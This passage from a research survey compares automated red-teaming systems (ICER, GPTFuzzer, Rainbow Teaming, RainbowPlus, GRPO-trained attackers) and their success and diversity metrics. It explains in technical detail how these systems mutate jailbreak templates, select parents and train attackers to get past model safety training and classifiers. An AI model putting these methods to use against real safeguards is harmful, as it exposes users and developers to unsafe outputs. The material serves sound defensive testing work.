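The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the strategy of a randomly chosen attack is. Taking the exponential converts the entropy into a number of strategies. An attacker that divides its attacks equally among four strategies scores exactly 4. One that uses a single strategy for 70% of its attacks and three others for 10% each scores about 2.6, although a simple count of strategies would also give it 4.

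ICER scored 5.41, FLIRT 2.38 and the fixed exemplars 1.61. All three figures match the published label counts. The figure for Ring-A-Bell, another attack in the comparison, doesn't match its counts, so at least one of the two is wrong.

ICER's lead depends on how finely the labels divide the attacks. Three of the labels describe different ways of presenting the request as art. A reader could reasonably count these as one strategy, and merging them lowers ICER's score from 5.41 to about 2.4, almost the same as FLIRT's.

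The size of that fall also shows how common the artistic framing was. Merging three labels removes only the entropy among them, which is at most their combined share of the attacks times ln 3 (about 1.10). The entropy fell from ln 5.41 to about ln 2.4, a drop of roughly 0.81, so the three labels must cover at least 0.81 / 1.10, or nearly three quarters, of ICER's attacks.

Merging the labels may be the wrong choice. If one kind of artistic framing gets past a filter that stops another, a developer needs to know about both. But if the developer plans to train the target to recognise art as an excuse, the three kinds are mostly the same problem. The merged score also isn't directly comparable with FLIRT's 2.38, because merging the same labels would lower FLIRT's score too if its attacks used more than one of them.

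A language model assigned the labels, so the result also depends on its judgement. It might give one trick two labels because the wording differs, and the wording varies a lot because ICER writes a new version of each request. People could label a sample of the attacks with the same list to measure how often this happens, then draw up their own list to test whether the categories make sense.

### Newer attackers

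Chin and colleagues did not compare ICER with two newer systems that train the attacker. Cao and colleagues trained theirs by preference optimisation. In *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models Through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text as input, on more than 6,000 example conversations covering seven types of attack. The model uses feedback from each attempt to revise the prompt.

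Xu and colleagues report a success rate of more than 90% within five iterations. ICER reached 48.71% with an average of 4.3 iterations per request, but differences in the targets, requests and judges could account for much of the gap. ICER has the advantage of needing no training data, so a developer can start with three harmless captions and a list of requests. Xu and colleagues had to build a large set of example attacks before they could run their attacker.

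## GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming: rewriting one stored attack at a time

FLIRT and ICER show the attacker several earlier attacks and have it write something similar. GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming also store attacks, but they usually pick one at a time (the parent) and instruct the attacker to rewrite it in a particular way. The attacker therefore doesn't have to infer what several successful attacks have in common. The variety of the new attacks depends mainly on which parents the system picks and which changes it requests.

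### GPTFuzzer's cycle

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts fuzzing to jailbreak chat models. Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program many altered inputs and keeping those that expose new behaviour. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) published a revised version as *LLM-Fuzzer*.

The bank starts with 77 jailbreak templates that people had shared online. A template is a reusable text, often a made-up scenario with its own rules, that has a gap for a forbidden question. The researchers left out templates that someone would have to adapt by hand for each question.

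In each cycle, the system picks a template from the bank and one of five rewriting instructions. Depending on the instruction, the attacker, a version of ChatGPT, writes a new template in the same style, adds text at the beginning, shortens the template, rephrases every sentence, or merges the template with a second one. The system puts a forbidden question in the new template's gap and sends the result to the target. It adds the new template to the bank if the judge decides that the answer contains forbidden content, and discards it otherwise.

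Merging is the only instruction that uses more than one parent, and there is weak evidence that it helps. When Yu and colleagues allowed only one instruction per run, the best template from merging worked on 47% of questions, compared with 23% to 39% for the best templates from the other four instructions. But in 2024, removing merging from the full system lowered the success rate by only 5 to 6 percentage points, about as much as removing the instruction to add text.

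### Proven and neglected templates

Like ICER, GPTFuzzer has to divide its attempts between templates with good records and those it has hardly tried. ICER uses Thompson sampling, which relies on random draws. The main rule that GPTFuzzer builds on, the upper confidence bound (UCB), involves no chance. It picks the template with the highest value of

r̄ + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where r̄ is the average reward from rewriting that template, n is how often the system has picked it, N is the total number of picks so far, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for neglected templates, and it shrinks each time the system picks the template.

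Suppose the system has made 200 picks. Template A has an average reward of 0.5 after 49 picks, and template B has 0.1 after four. With c = 0.5, A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.83, so the system picks B next. With c = 0.25, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.46, so it picks A. B scores higher only if c is above about 0.4.

Under UCB, a template that does well early and its descendants can still dominate the search. Yu and colleagues' own rule, MCTS-Explore, arranges the bank as a family tree to prevent this. The human templates sit just below the root, and each successful rewrite sits below its parent. Selection starts at the root and follows the branch with the best UCB-style score at each level. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) continues until it reaches a template with no rewrites below it, so a good template becomes unavailable once it has produced one success. MCTS-Explore has a 10% chance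 of stopping at each step, so it can reuse such templates.

MCTS-Explore also reduces the reward by 0.1 for every node on the path, including the root. A successful template always gets at least 0.2. If the chosen parent is two rewrites away from a human template, the path has four nodes and the reduction is 0.4. A new template that works on 60 of 100 questions then gets 0.2, the same as one that works on a single question. The search spreads out more, partly because the rewards no longer distinguish good templates from poor ones.

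The 2024 experiments compared five selection rules for attacking Llama 2 7B, using 100 questions that none of the 77 human templates could get it to answer. Each new template's reward was the share of these questions on which it worked. Testing a template took 100 queries, so the budget of 50,000 queries allowed 500 new templates per run. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column is the share of questions on which at least one of the five best templates worked.

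| Selection rule | Best template | Best five together |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Taking turns | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| UCB | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary tree search | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| MCTS-Explore | 57.8% | 85.0% |

UCB beat random choice by about 20 points on the best template and 26 on the best five, while ICER gained only 5.4 points from ranking its exemplars. GPTFuzzer probably gained more because it had so few attempts. Taking turns gives each of the 77 human templates about six rewrites at most, and many are poor starting points for this target.

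The extra benefit of MCTS-Explore is less certain. It led UCB by 4.0 and 3.3 points, while its own results had standard deviations of 3.0 and 3.6 points across runs. Yu and colleagues designed it to make the templates more varied, but none of their metrics measures diversity. Their evidence is drawings of the search trees, which show MCTS-Explore spreading its attempts over more branches than UCB, though templates from different branches can still use the same trick.

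### How good the human templates need to be

In the 2023 experiments, the human templates needed no rewriting against weaker targets. The best one worked on 99 of 100 questions against both ChatGPT and Vicuna 7B, an open model. Against Llama 2 7B, which had more safety training, the best one worked on 20 questions, and 47 of the 77 templates never worked. For 46 of the 100 questions, no human template could get Llama 2 to answer.

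Yu and colleagues tried GPTFuzzer on these 46 questions, one at a time, with up to 500 queries each. They also ran a longer search for templates that work on many questions, using all 100 questions and 50,000 queries. They repeated both tests with four sets of starting templates.

| Starting templates | Questions answered, out of 46 | Average queries | Best template, 100 questions | Best five, 100 questions |
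|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five best | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

Good starting templates save a lot of time when the search is short. In the longer search, templates that had never worked did about as well as the others. Yu and colleagues suggest that the failed templates contain useful techniques but are too weak on their own, or that Llama 2's developers had trained the model against the templates' exact wording.

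In the one-question tests, GPTFuzzer adds a new template to the bank only if it succeeds, and the run ends at the first success. If each question starts with a fresh bank, as the description implies, the bank never grows during a run, the selection rule has no rewards to learn from, and every success comes from rewriting human-written templates once. That would make the result more worrying for developers who train a model to refuse known jailbreaks, because one round of rewriting would often have been enough to get past that training.

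Some of these successes may be false alarms. The judge was a small classifier that the researchers trained on hand-labelled answers from ChatGPT. On answers it hadn't seen, it caught 94.1% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the rest. At that false-alarm rate, a target that never gave a forbidden answer would almost certainly be flagged at least once in 500 queries. The rate on Llama 2's answers must have been much lower, because 25 of the 46 questions in the weakest group went through 500 queries without one flagged answer. But even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce at least one false success within 500 queries for 39% of questions.

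Starting with human templates also limits what GPTFuzzer can discover. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the new templates often share phrases and structures with the old ones, and that entirely new kinds of attack are hard to find. The system also leaves the forbidden question unchanged, so a keyword filter could block many of the attacks.

The templates transferred to other models. The researchers developed a set on three models and tried the best five on 100 new questions. In the 2023 tests, for more than 90% of the questions, at least one of the five worked against Anthropic's Claude 2. The figure for GPT-4 was more than 60%. In the 2024 tests, the templates did worst against Google's Gemini, then a very recent model, which Yu and colleagues think had probably undergone extensive red teaming.

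### Rainbow Teaming's grid

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) used a fixed-size grid instead of a growing bank. One axis has ten risk categories, such as fraud, self-harm and cybercrime, and the other has ten attack styles, such as role play, slang, misspellings and emotional manipulation. Each of the 100 cells holds one attack. The design comes from MAP-Elites, a 2015 search algorithm that keeps the best solution of each type instead of only the best overall.

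Each pass starts with two choices. The system draws a parent from the grid, with every stored attack equally likely, and it picks the cell that the new attack should fill. The second choice favours cells whose current attack is weak. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, estimates the probability F that the target's answer to each stored attack is unsafe, and the chance of picking a cell is proportional to

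exp(−F / 0.1)

This is the formula Perez and colleagues used to favour high-scoring questions, with the sign reversed to favour weak cells. The published pseudocode for Rainbow Teaming omits the minus sign and so would favour strong cells, but the accompanying explanation makes clear that weak cells are the intended target.

The attacker, Llama 2 70B, then rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style. A role-play prompt about planning a crime might become a prompt about fraud, and then one full of misspellings. Rainbow Teaming uses in-context learning for each rewrite, with a few fixed examples in the instructions that show the attacker how to make the change. FLIRT's exemplars, by contrast, change as the search finds new attacks.

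Before testing the new prompt, the system compares its wording with the parent's using BLEU and discards it if the overlap is too high. This filter removed about 24% of rewrites. If a rewrite passes, the target answers it, and a judge, also Llama 2 70B, picks the more harmful of that answer and the target's answer to the attack already in the cell. The judge repeats the comparison several times, with the answers in both orders, and the majority result determines which attack is stored in the cell.

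Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons because a score has a maximum. Once an attack reaches it, no later attack can score higher, even one that draws a more harmful answer. They also tested a version that used Llama Guard's score instead. It did better than the comparison version when Llama Guard measured success but worse when GPT-4 did, which suggests that the attacks had started to exploit Llama Guard's mistakes. It also made few changes to the grid after the scores reached the maximum.

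### How the grid enforces diversity

In FLIRT, a near-copy of a strong exemplar can replace a different but weaker one unless the diversity objective has enough weight. Rainbow Teaming needs no such weight because a new attack can replace only the attack in its own cell. A very effective role-play attack about fraud, for example, can't replace a weak attack about self-harm written in slang. Every cell is equally likely to supply the next parent, which prevents one successful family of attacks from dominating as it can in GPTFuzzer.

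The grid alone doesn't ensure variety, because one text can fit several cells. Without the BLEU filter, 99% of the stored attacks succeeded, but they shared much of their wording across cells, with a Self-BLEU of 0.79. With the filter, 92% succeeded and Self-BLEU fell to 0.42. Developers still have to trade some success for variety by choosing how much overlap to allow. The filter compares each new attack only with its parent, so two rewrites of the same parent can enter different cells even if they are nearly identical.

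The cell labels also describe what the attacker was supposed to write. Samvelyan and colleagues deliberately left out a classifier that would sort new attacks into cells, because it could make mistakes and because the attacker might neglect whole categories if left to choose. Their results partly support the risk labels. Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the answer was unsafe in the cell's own risk category, and 95% of the attacks on Llama 2 7B met this standard. There was no similar check on the style labels.

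*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* uses two measures of how well a set of attacks fills a grid. *Coverage* is the share of cells that contain an attack, and the *QD-Score* is the sum of the scores of the best attack in each cell. An attacker with one attack scoring 0.9 in each of 100 cells has a QD-Score of 90, while an attacker with 1,000 attacks all in one cell has a QD-Score of at most 1.

### Success and coverage

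After 2,000 passes, about 92% of the attacks in the grid succeeded against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, as judged by GPT-4. These rates cover only the 100 prompts Rainbow Teaming keeps, so they are not comparable with FLIRT's, which cover every prompt the attacker writes. Each pass produced at least 16 rewrites, so a run generated at least 32,000 prompts to fill those 100 places.

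GPT-4's labels don't seem to have inflated the success rate. Four of the researchers labelled 100 attacks on Llama 2, some of them against a version with extra safety instructions. They counted 70% as successes, while GPT-4 counted 66% and Llama Guard 77%.

Coverage is not very informative in the safety tests, because an empty cell accepts the first rewrite that passes the filter, whether or not it succeeds. It is more informative in a separate experiment, where the attacker wrote trivia questions that Llama 2 7B would get wrong but a larger model would get right. Rainbow Teaming filled 97% of that grid. A version that wrote each question from scratch filled 90%, and its questions were less successful and more repetitive. Reusing stored questions therefore improved both quality and variety, at least on trivia. In the safety tests, the full system also had a higher success rate than two other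 versions, one that wrote attacks from scratch and one that rewrote attacks only within their own cells.

Rainbow Teaming is much less effective when the developer specifies exactly what the attack should make the target do. Samvelyan and colleagues ran it on 100 specific harmful behaviours from the benchmark JailbreakBench, with ten attack styles for each. Llama Guard classified 66 of the 1,000 resulting prompts as successes, covering 41 behaviours, even though each prompt had four tries. JailbreakBench's own classifier counted only eight successes. In a broad category such as fraud, the attacker can choose among many possible requests and find one that the target will answer. A full grid therefore shows that the target has some weakness in every cell, but not that it would answer most requests of that type.

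PAIR, an earlier method that refines a prompt for one request at a time, did worse on the same behaviours with the same attacker. Llama Guard classified 14 of PAIR's 2,000 prompts as successful.

### Training the target on the attacks

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the attacks to make Llama 2 7B safer. They filled 15 grids, trained the model to refuse the 1,200 attacks in 12 of them, and tested it on the 300 attacks in the other three. The success rate of those 300 attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%. Scores on tests of general knowledge and maths fell by less than one percentage point.

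That test was fairly easy, because the same attacker had written all 15 grids using the same categories and instructions. When the researchers ran Rainbow Teaming again on the trained model, the success rate was 39%. This was less than half the rate for a new search before training, but the model was still far from safe. Testing only on the old attacks would have missed most of its remaining vulnerability.

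### Failures outside the axes

The main objection to a grid is that people have to choose its axes. If a type of attack has no row or column, the system never targets it, and the developer may mistake a full grid for a complete test. Samvelyan and colleagues list this among the method's limitations and suggest that a future system could discover its own categories.

The later *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels its cells by attack strategy and by encoding, the form in which the attack disguises its text. Rainbow Teaming's grid has no encoding axis; its closest attack styles are misspellings and word play. Because the axes differ, each system could fill its own grid and still miss failures that the other would find. Named cells still help developers see which kinds of attack worked and group them for repair.

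An alternative is to let the categories form during the search. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) groups prompts into "species" by text similarity and uses these groups to choose parents. It tests two similarity measures and two grouping methods, with ten runs of 2,000 prompts for each combination. The most effective prompts became less diverse in meaning in all four combinations, and having more species did not reliably make them more diverse.

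This approach still requires someone to decide what counts as similar, and that decision is harder to inspect than a list of ten attack styles. Sentence embeddings produced species that mostly kept to one topic. The other measure counted prompts as similar when a model judged that each implied the other. With one of the grouping methods, it produced a few large species that mixed unrelated topics.

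### RainbowPlus

Samvelyan and colleagues also acknowledge that a grid with one attack per cell can return only as many attacks as it has cells. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes this limit by allowing more than one attack per cell. It still rewrites one parent at a time, but it produces 20 rewrites per pass, using a few examples suited to the chosen risk and style. A small version of Llama Guard scores each answer separately, and every attack whose answer scores above 0.6 joins the cell, even if it doesn't beat the attacks already there.

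Dang and colleagues compared RainbowPlus with their own rerun of Rainbow Teaming, starting from six sets of harmful questions. The table gives success rates averaged across the six sets. The "best per cell" column includes only the highest-scoring attack in each cell.

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, all attacks | RainbowPlus, best per cell | Attacks kept by RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
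| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 71.3% | 86.4% | 8,100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% | 7,165 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 81.6% | 91.7% | 6,370 |
| Ministral 8B | 59.1% | 88.1% | 96.2% | 10,418 |

The summary of results in *RainbowPlus* combines two of these columns by pairing the 10,418 attacks with a success rate of 95.55%. That rate comes from the version that counts one attack per cell. The full collection succeeded 87.39% of the time on the same set of questions.

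Some of RainbowPlus's improvement over Rainbow Teaming probably comes from how the two systems were compared. As Dang and colleagues describe it, Rainbow Teaming writes one new prompt per pass, so each cell gets about ten attempts in 1,000 passes, while RainbowPlus gives each cell about 200. In the original Rainbow Teaming experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues gave each cell at least 320. Rainbow Teaming also stores a failed attack if a cell is empty, which lowers its success rate, while RainbowPlus leaves the cell empty.

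The threshold has a similar effect on the success rate. In a shorter test on Llama 2 7B, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the success rate from 66% to 94% because selection was stricter. But it also reduced the number of attacks kept from 210 to 102, so the number of successful attacks fell from about 139 to 96.

It is unclear whether the thousands of extra attacks are varied. Dang and colleagues report a diversity score of about 0.84 for both systems on most targets, using 1 − Self-BLEU on single words. They calculated it only for the version with one attack per cell, because scoring the full collection would have taken too much computation. On Ministral, the full collection averages about 104 attacks per cell, and the grid does not prevent them from being rewordings of one another. RainbowPlus also draws parents evenly from all stored attacks, so a cell with 500 attacks supplies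 50 times as many parents as a cell with 10. Successful families of attacks can therefore dominate again, as in GPTFuzzer.

On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus succeeded on an average of 81.1% of requests across 12 target models. AutoDAN-Turbo, a system that builds its own collection of jailbreak strategies, averaged 77.2%. Most of the targets were older open models with about 7 billion parameters. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, RainbowPlus succeeded on 29.0% of requests and AutoDAN-Turbo on 26.8%. RainbowPlus did worse than AutoDAN-Turbo against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, with 6.0% compared to 20.5%.

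## Reinforcement-learning attackers rewarded only for success

GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming keep successful attacks in a bank, so a kind of attack that worked stays available after the attacker moves on to others. A reinforcement-learning attacker usually has no bank, so nothing brings back a kind of attack it has stopped writing. In 2022, Perez and colleagues' most successful attacker had narrowed to questions about being invisible. Experiments from 2026 with newer training methods showed similar narrowing and began to reveal where in training it arises.

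### How GRPO scores a group of attacks

Most of these newer attackers learn through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed in 2024 to train a maths model. The attacker writes several attacks for the same forbidden request, and GRPO compares each attack with the rest of the group. In the simplest version, the reward r is 1 if the judge counts the attack as a success and 0 if it doesn't. The attack's advantage is

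A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. It also limits how much one update can gain by changing the probability of any word, and usually includes a KL penalty.

Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If three of the successes present the request as fiction and the fourth asks for a translation, all four get +1.73, because the formula doesn't reward an attack for being different. The three fiction attacks together get three times the advantage of the translation.

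An attack's advantage also depends on how well the others do. If a share p of the whole group succeeds, a kind of attack that succeeds at rate q gets an average advantage of

(q − p) / √(p(1 − p))

When a quarter of the group succeeds, a kind of attack that works half the time has an average advantage of +0.58, so training makes it more common. Once 60% of the group succeeds, its average advantage is −0.20 and training makes it rarer, even though it still works half the time. A developer would still want to know about the failures it exposes.

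### AdvGRPO

In June 2026, Microsoft researchers described the AdvGRPO system in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. They trained attackers with 7 to 14 billion parameters against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which also acted as the judge during training. The reward was more detailed than success or failure. Most of it depended on how relevant, harmful and detailed the target's answer was, and a smaller part on whether the attack stuck to the request, followed the assigned approach and read coherently. None of it depended on how the attacks differed from one another.

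Training made the attackers much more successful on held-out requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. With a single message, the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate rose from 23.3% to 79.1%. In conversations of up to five turns, it rose from 59.1% to 90.0%. Models whose safety training had been removed did much worse as attackers, with a best result of 52.5%, so willingness to write attacks is not enough to make a model a strong attacker.

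But the attacker almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or a crime novel. The researchers tried two remedies based on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or parts of words). The first was a bonus for higher entropy in the first five tokens, where the attack's framing begins. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), rescales the training updates to keep entropy steady. The table compares three attackers trained identically except for the remedy.

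| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points and mostly changed surface details of the attacks. Some mentioned a documentary, a screenplay or a training course, but all still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. Raising the maximum bonus from 0.1 to 0.15 made the text incoherent. OPEFO had little effect, partly because entropy was already close to level and needed little correction, so this was a weak test of that method. Still, the results show that token entropy is a poor measure of variety, because a model can spread its probability over many opening words that nearly all lead to a thriller.

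The comparison leaves out the untrained attacker, so it can't show how much variety the training had removed.

The narrow attacks may also have limited what the target learned. In other runs, the researchers alternated between training the attacker and training the target, Qwen2.5-7B. Training with the 14-billion-parameter attacker lowered the success rate of HarmBench attacks on the target from 18.8% to 4.7%, and the rate on WildGuardTest, another standard test, from 23.7% to 1.7%. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%, while a rival method, AdvGame, lowered it to 10.3%.

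*Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that the target did poorly on DAN because it had trained against too few kinds of attack. That is plausible, but AdvGame also uses a different training algorithm, and the comparison doesn't cover how varied AdvGame's attacks are. A better test would train two copies of the target the same way, one against varied attacks and one against only a few kinds.

### Attack diversity retention

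Tava tried to reproduce this narrowing and measure it during training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Before each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 AdvBench requests, and each attack earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Each run had 24 attacker updates, and after every second one, Tava trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.005, compared with 0.1 in AdvGRPO, whose attacker had narrowed.

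To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests after every update. Eight attacks make 28 pairs. Let d_b(u) be the mean embedding distance over the pairs for request b after update u. Attack diversity retention is then

Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where both sums run over the requests and d_b(0) is the distance for the untrained attacker. In one run, the mean distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, which gives a retention of 0.60.

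Comparing only attacks on the same request avoids the problem that embeddings can mostly reflect an attack's subject rather than its strategy. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to combine 50 requests with several known attack strategies, then compared the embeddings of the results. In one of the four tests, attacks with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered this to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35.

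By the end of training, the three runs had kept 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their initial spread. The share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded had risen from 4%, 0% and 0% to 85%, 58% and 77%. Tava measured success against the original target, so the increase reflects changes in the attacker alone.

In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied before their diversity declined, and one of these runs reached a retention of 1.66 after its second update. A developer who checked diversity only in the first few updates could have concluded that training was increasing it.

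Fiction and other hypothetical framings also grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. But the third run lost about as much spread as the others, even though it ended with a fairly even mix in which no strategy made up more than a third of successes. The loss of whole strategies therefore can't be the only reason spread fell.

Across Song and colleagues' four tests, attacks that shared a strategy were only 19% to 29% closer together than attacks on the same request with different strategies. Tava's attackers lost more of their spread, 37% to 39%, which again suggests that they were also repeating themselves within each strategy. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different encoders.

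Part of the measured loss came from the attacks growing longer during training, because longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings even when an untrained model writes them. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the loss shrank by about a fifth, and final retention in the three runs was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The second run's attacks grew by only 16% but narrowed as much as those in the other two runs.

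Tava stopped training after seeing that retention had fallen below 0.75 in all three runs. Stopping then may make the final figures look a little worse than a fixed end date would have.

### A fixed target and an adapting one

The target's training may be one cause of the narrowing. As the target learns to refuse more attacks, fewer kinds may still work. To test this, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared three new runs that started from the same models and random seed. One trained the target as before, one left it fixed, and one trained the target but halved the attacker's learning rate.

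| | Adapting target | Fixed target | Adapting target, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Success rate after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker's attacks became less diverse even when the target never changed, so training the target isn't necessary for this to happen. Diversity fell sooner against the fixed target, with retention first dropping below 0.75 after 10 updates, compared with 16 against the adapting target. This makes sense, because an attack that the target never learns to refuse keeps earning rewards. By the end, the two runs had lost about the same amount of diversity, though the attacker facing the adapting target had become more successful.

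At update 12, the run with half the learning rate seems to have kept all its diversity, but it had hardly learned to attack. Tava also compared the runs at points where 40% to 50% of the attacks succeeded. Mean retention of diversity was 0.75 with half the learning rate, 0.93 with the normal rate and an adapting target, and 0.68 with a fixed target. Slower training mostly postponed both the success and the loss of diversity. These averages are uncertain because each comes from no more than four checkpoints.

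With one run per condition, some of the differences must be due to chance. The first two runs had identical settings until the target's first update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. The adapting target's 0.89 also looks unusually high, because the three runs in the first study had fallen to 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates. The average of all four is 0.76, so the true gap between an adapting and a fixed target at that stage is probably closer to 0.25 than to 0.4. The similar results at update 24 are more reliable, since the earlier runs varied much less towards the end.

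*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* also found more variety with an adapting target. One model learned to play both attacker and target, and its attacks were 17.8% more diverse, by embedding distance, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target. The fixed-target attacker drifted towards a few topics, such as disinformation campaigns, even when its starting requests were about other things. Given Tava's results, such a gap in diversity might close with longer training.

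In OpenAI's preliminary experiments for GPT-Red, attackers that trained alongside a single adapting target often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many targets with different weaknesses worked better, because the attacker had to find out what each one was vulnerable to. In one demonstration, the attacker faced nine targets, and the attacks it wrote for one did not always work on the others. All nine were fixed, so the differences between targets may matter more than whether they adapt. OpenAI gives no diversity scores for these experiments, so it is unclear how much variety the extra targets preserved.

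### How one kind of attack takes over

Tava's second study suggests that the reward is the most likely source of the narrowing. After the first round of writing, successful attacks were already more alike than attacks in general. In the three new runs, the mean distance between successes was 70% to 93% of the mean distance between all valid attacks on the same requests. Successes were also closer together than valid attacks overall at all 72 updates in the first study. An attacker that learns to write more like its successes is therefore learning from a narrower set of attacks than it wrote.

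Attacks that resembled earlier successes also worked more often. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same request from the previous round. Over updates 2 to 12, the new attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if that earlier attack had succeeded. The advantage was about the same for fixed and adapting targets, and it did not noticeably shrink after the target was updated. It was 10 to 14 points over the second half of training.

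A modest advantage in success rate can compound over updates. Tava tracked the most common four-word opening in each round. With the adapting target, attacks with that opening succeeded 35% of the time over updates 7 to 12, compared with 21% for other attacks. If each update multiplied the odds of an opening by 35/21, an opening used in 10% of attacks would reach 59% after five updates and 87% after eight. GRPO doesn't follow this rule exactly, and the actual rise was slower. The most common opening accounted for 7% to 16% of attacks over updates 7 to 11 and 83% to 88% over the last four updates.

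Late in the same run, attacks with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for attacks with the common opening. If 85% of attacks use the common opening, the overall success rate is about 60%, and the earlier formula gives attacks with other openings an average advantage of −0.17. Tava recorded averages between −0.12 and −0.18 over updates 17 to 21. Training was therefore making these attacks less likely, even though about half of them worked.

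This explanation fits the records, but Tava did not test it by changing the reward, and one result fits it poorly. In the first study's runs, strategies overrepresented among the successes did not reliably become more common in the next round (correlations between −0.01 and 0.15). The strategy labels may be too broad to show the effect. In one of those runs, attacks with the same strategy and request became more similar (their mean distance fell from 0.208 to 0.130) while the mix of strategies became more even.

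It is also unclear why some attacks had an initial advantage. They may have exploited a real weakness in the target or a common error by the judge. Tava used only the error-prone HarmBench classifier as its judge, and no human checked the classifier's decisions. If the classifier wrongly flags too many answers written as fiction, some of the narrowing would be towards attacks that produce false positives.

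The choice of diversity measure matters here too. Tava also compared the attacks by the three-word sequences they shared, and this measure stayed within 4% of its starting value in every run. It began at 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, because even attacks with the same opening and the same idea share few exact three-word sequences. A developer who relied on it would have missed the narrowing. Adjusting the embedding measure for length changed the final retention to 0.68 with the adapting target, 0.57 with the fixed one and 0.84 with half the learning rate. The first two runs still narrowed considerably, but length may account for about half of the third run's loss.

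### When training costs less variety

Song and colleagues compared trained attackers with attackers that rely on prompting alone. SEMA is trained to attack over several turns and is rewarded only for success. Crescendo prompts GPT-4o to lead a conversation gradually towards the forbidden request. The researchers measured the diversity of the attacks using embeddings, after removing the information that identified the request. On AdvBench, SEMA had a diversity score of 0.174, the lowest of the multi-turn methods, compared with 0.259 for Crescendo. Against Llama 3.1 8B, SEMA succeeded on 97.1% of requests within ten tries, and Crescendo on 85.8%.

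Results against newer targets were mixed. When the researchers replayed the same attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, Crescendo succeeded on 36.0% of requests and SEMA on 24.4%. On GPT-5-mini, SEMA succeeded on 26.9% and Crescendo on 17.7%. A narrow attacker can do well on a new target if the target shares the weakness the attacker learned to exploit.

TROJail, another attacker trained mainly on success, is an exception. Its diversity score of 0.340 was higher than that of any prompted method in the comparison. It succeeded on 65.8% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, far less often than SEMA. This is consistent with Tava's finding that attacks become less diverse as they become more successful, although TROJail also started from a smaller model than SEMA and used a different training method.

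In April 2026, Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B as a general-purpose attacker made it much more successful, with only a small loss of diversity. Each prompt gives the attacker a goal described in ordinary language, a specific example of that goal and a way to disguise the request. A larger model wrote the examples and disguises in advance, and combining them produced 36,220 training prompts. The reward was 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

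Training raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, and from 20.9% to 29.4% on new kinds. Among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse attacks.

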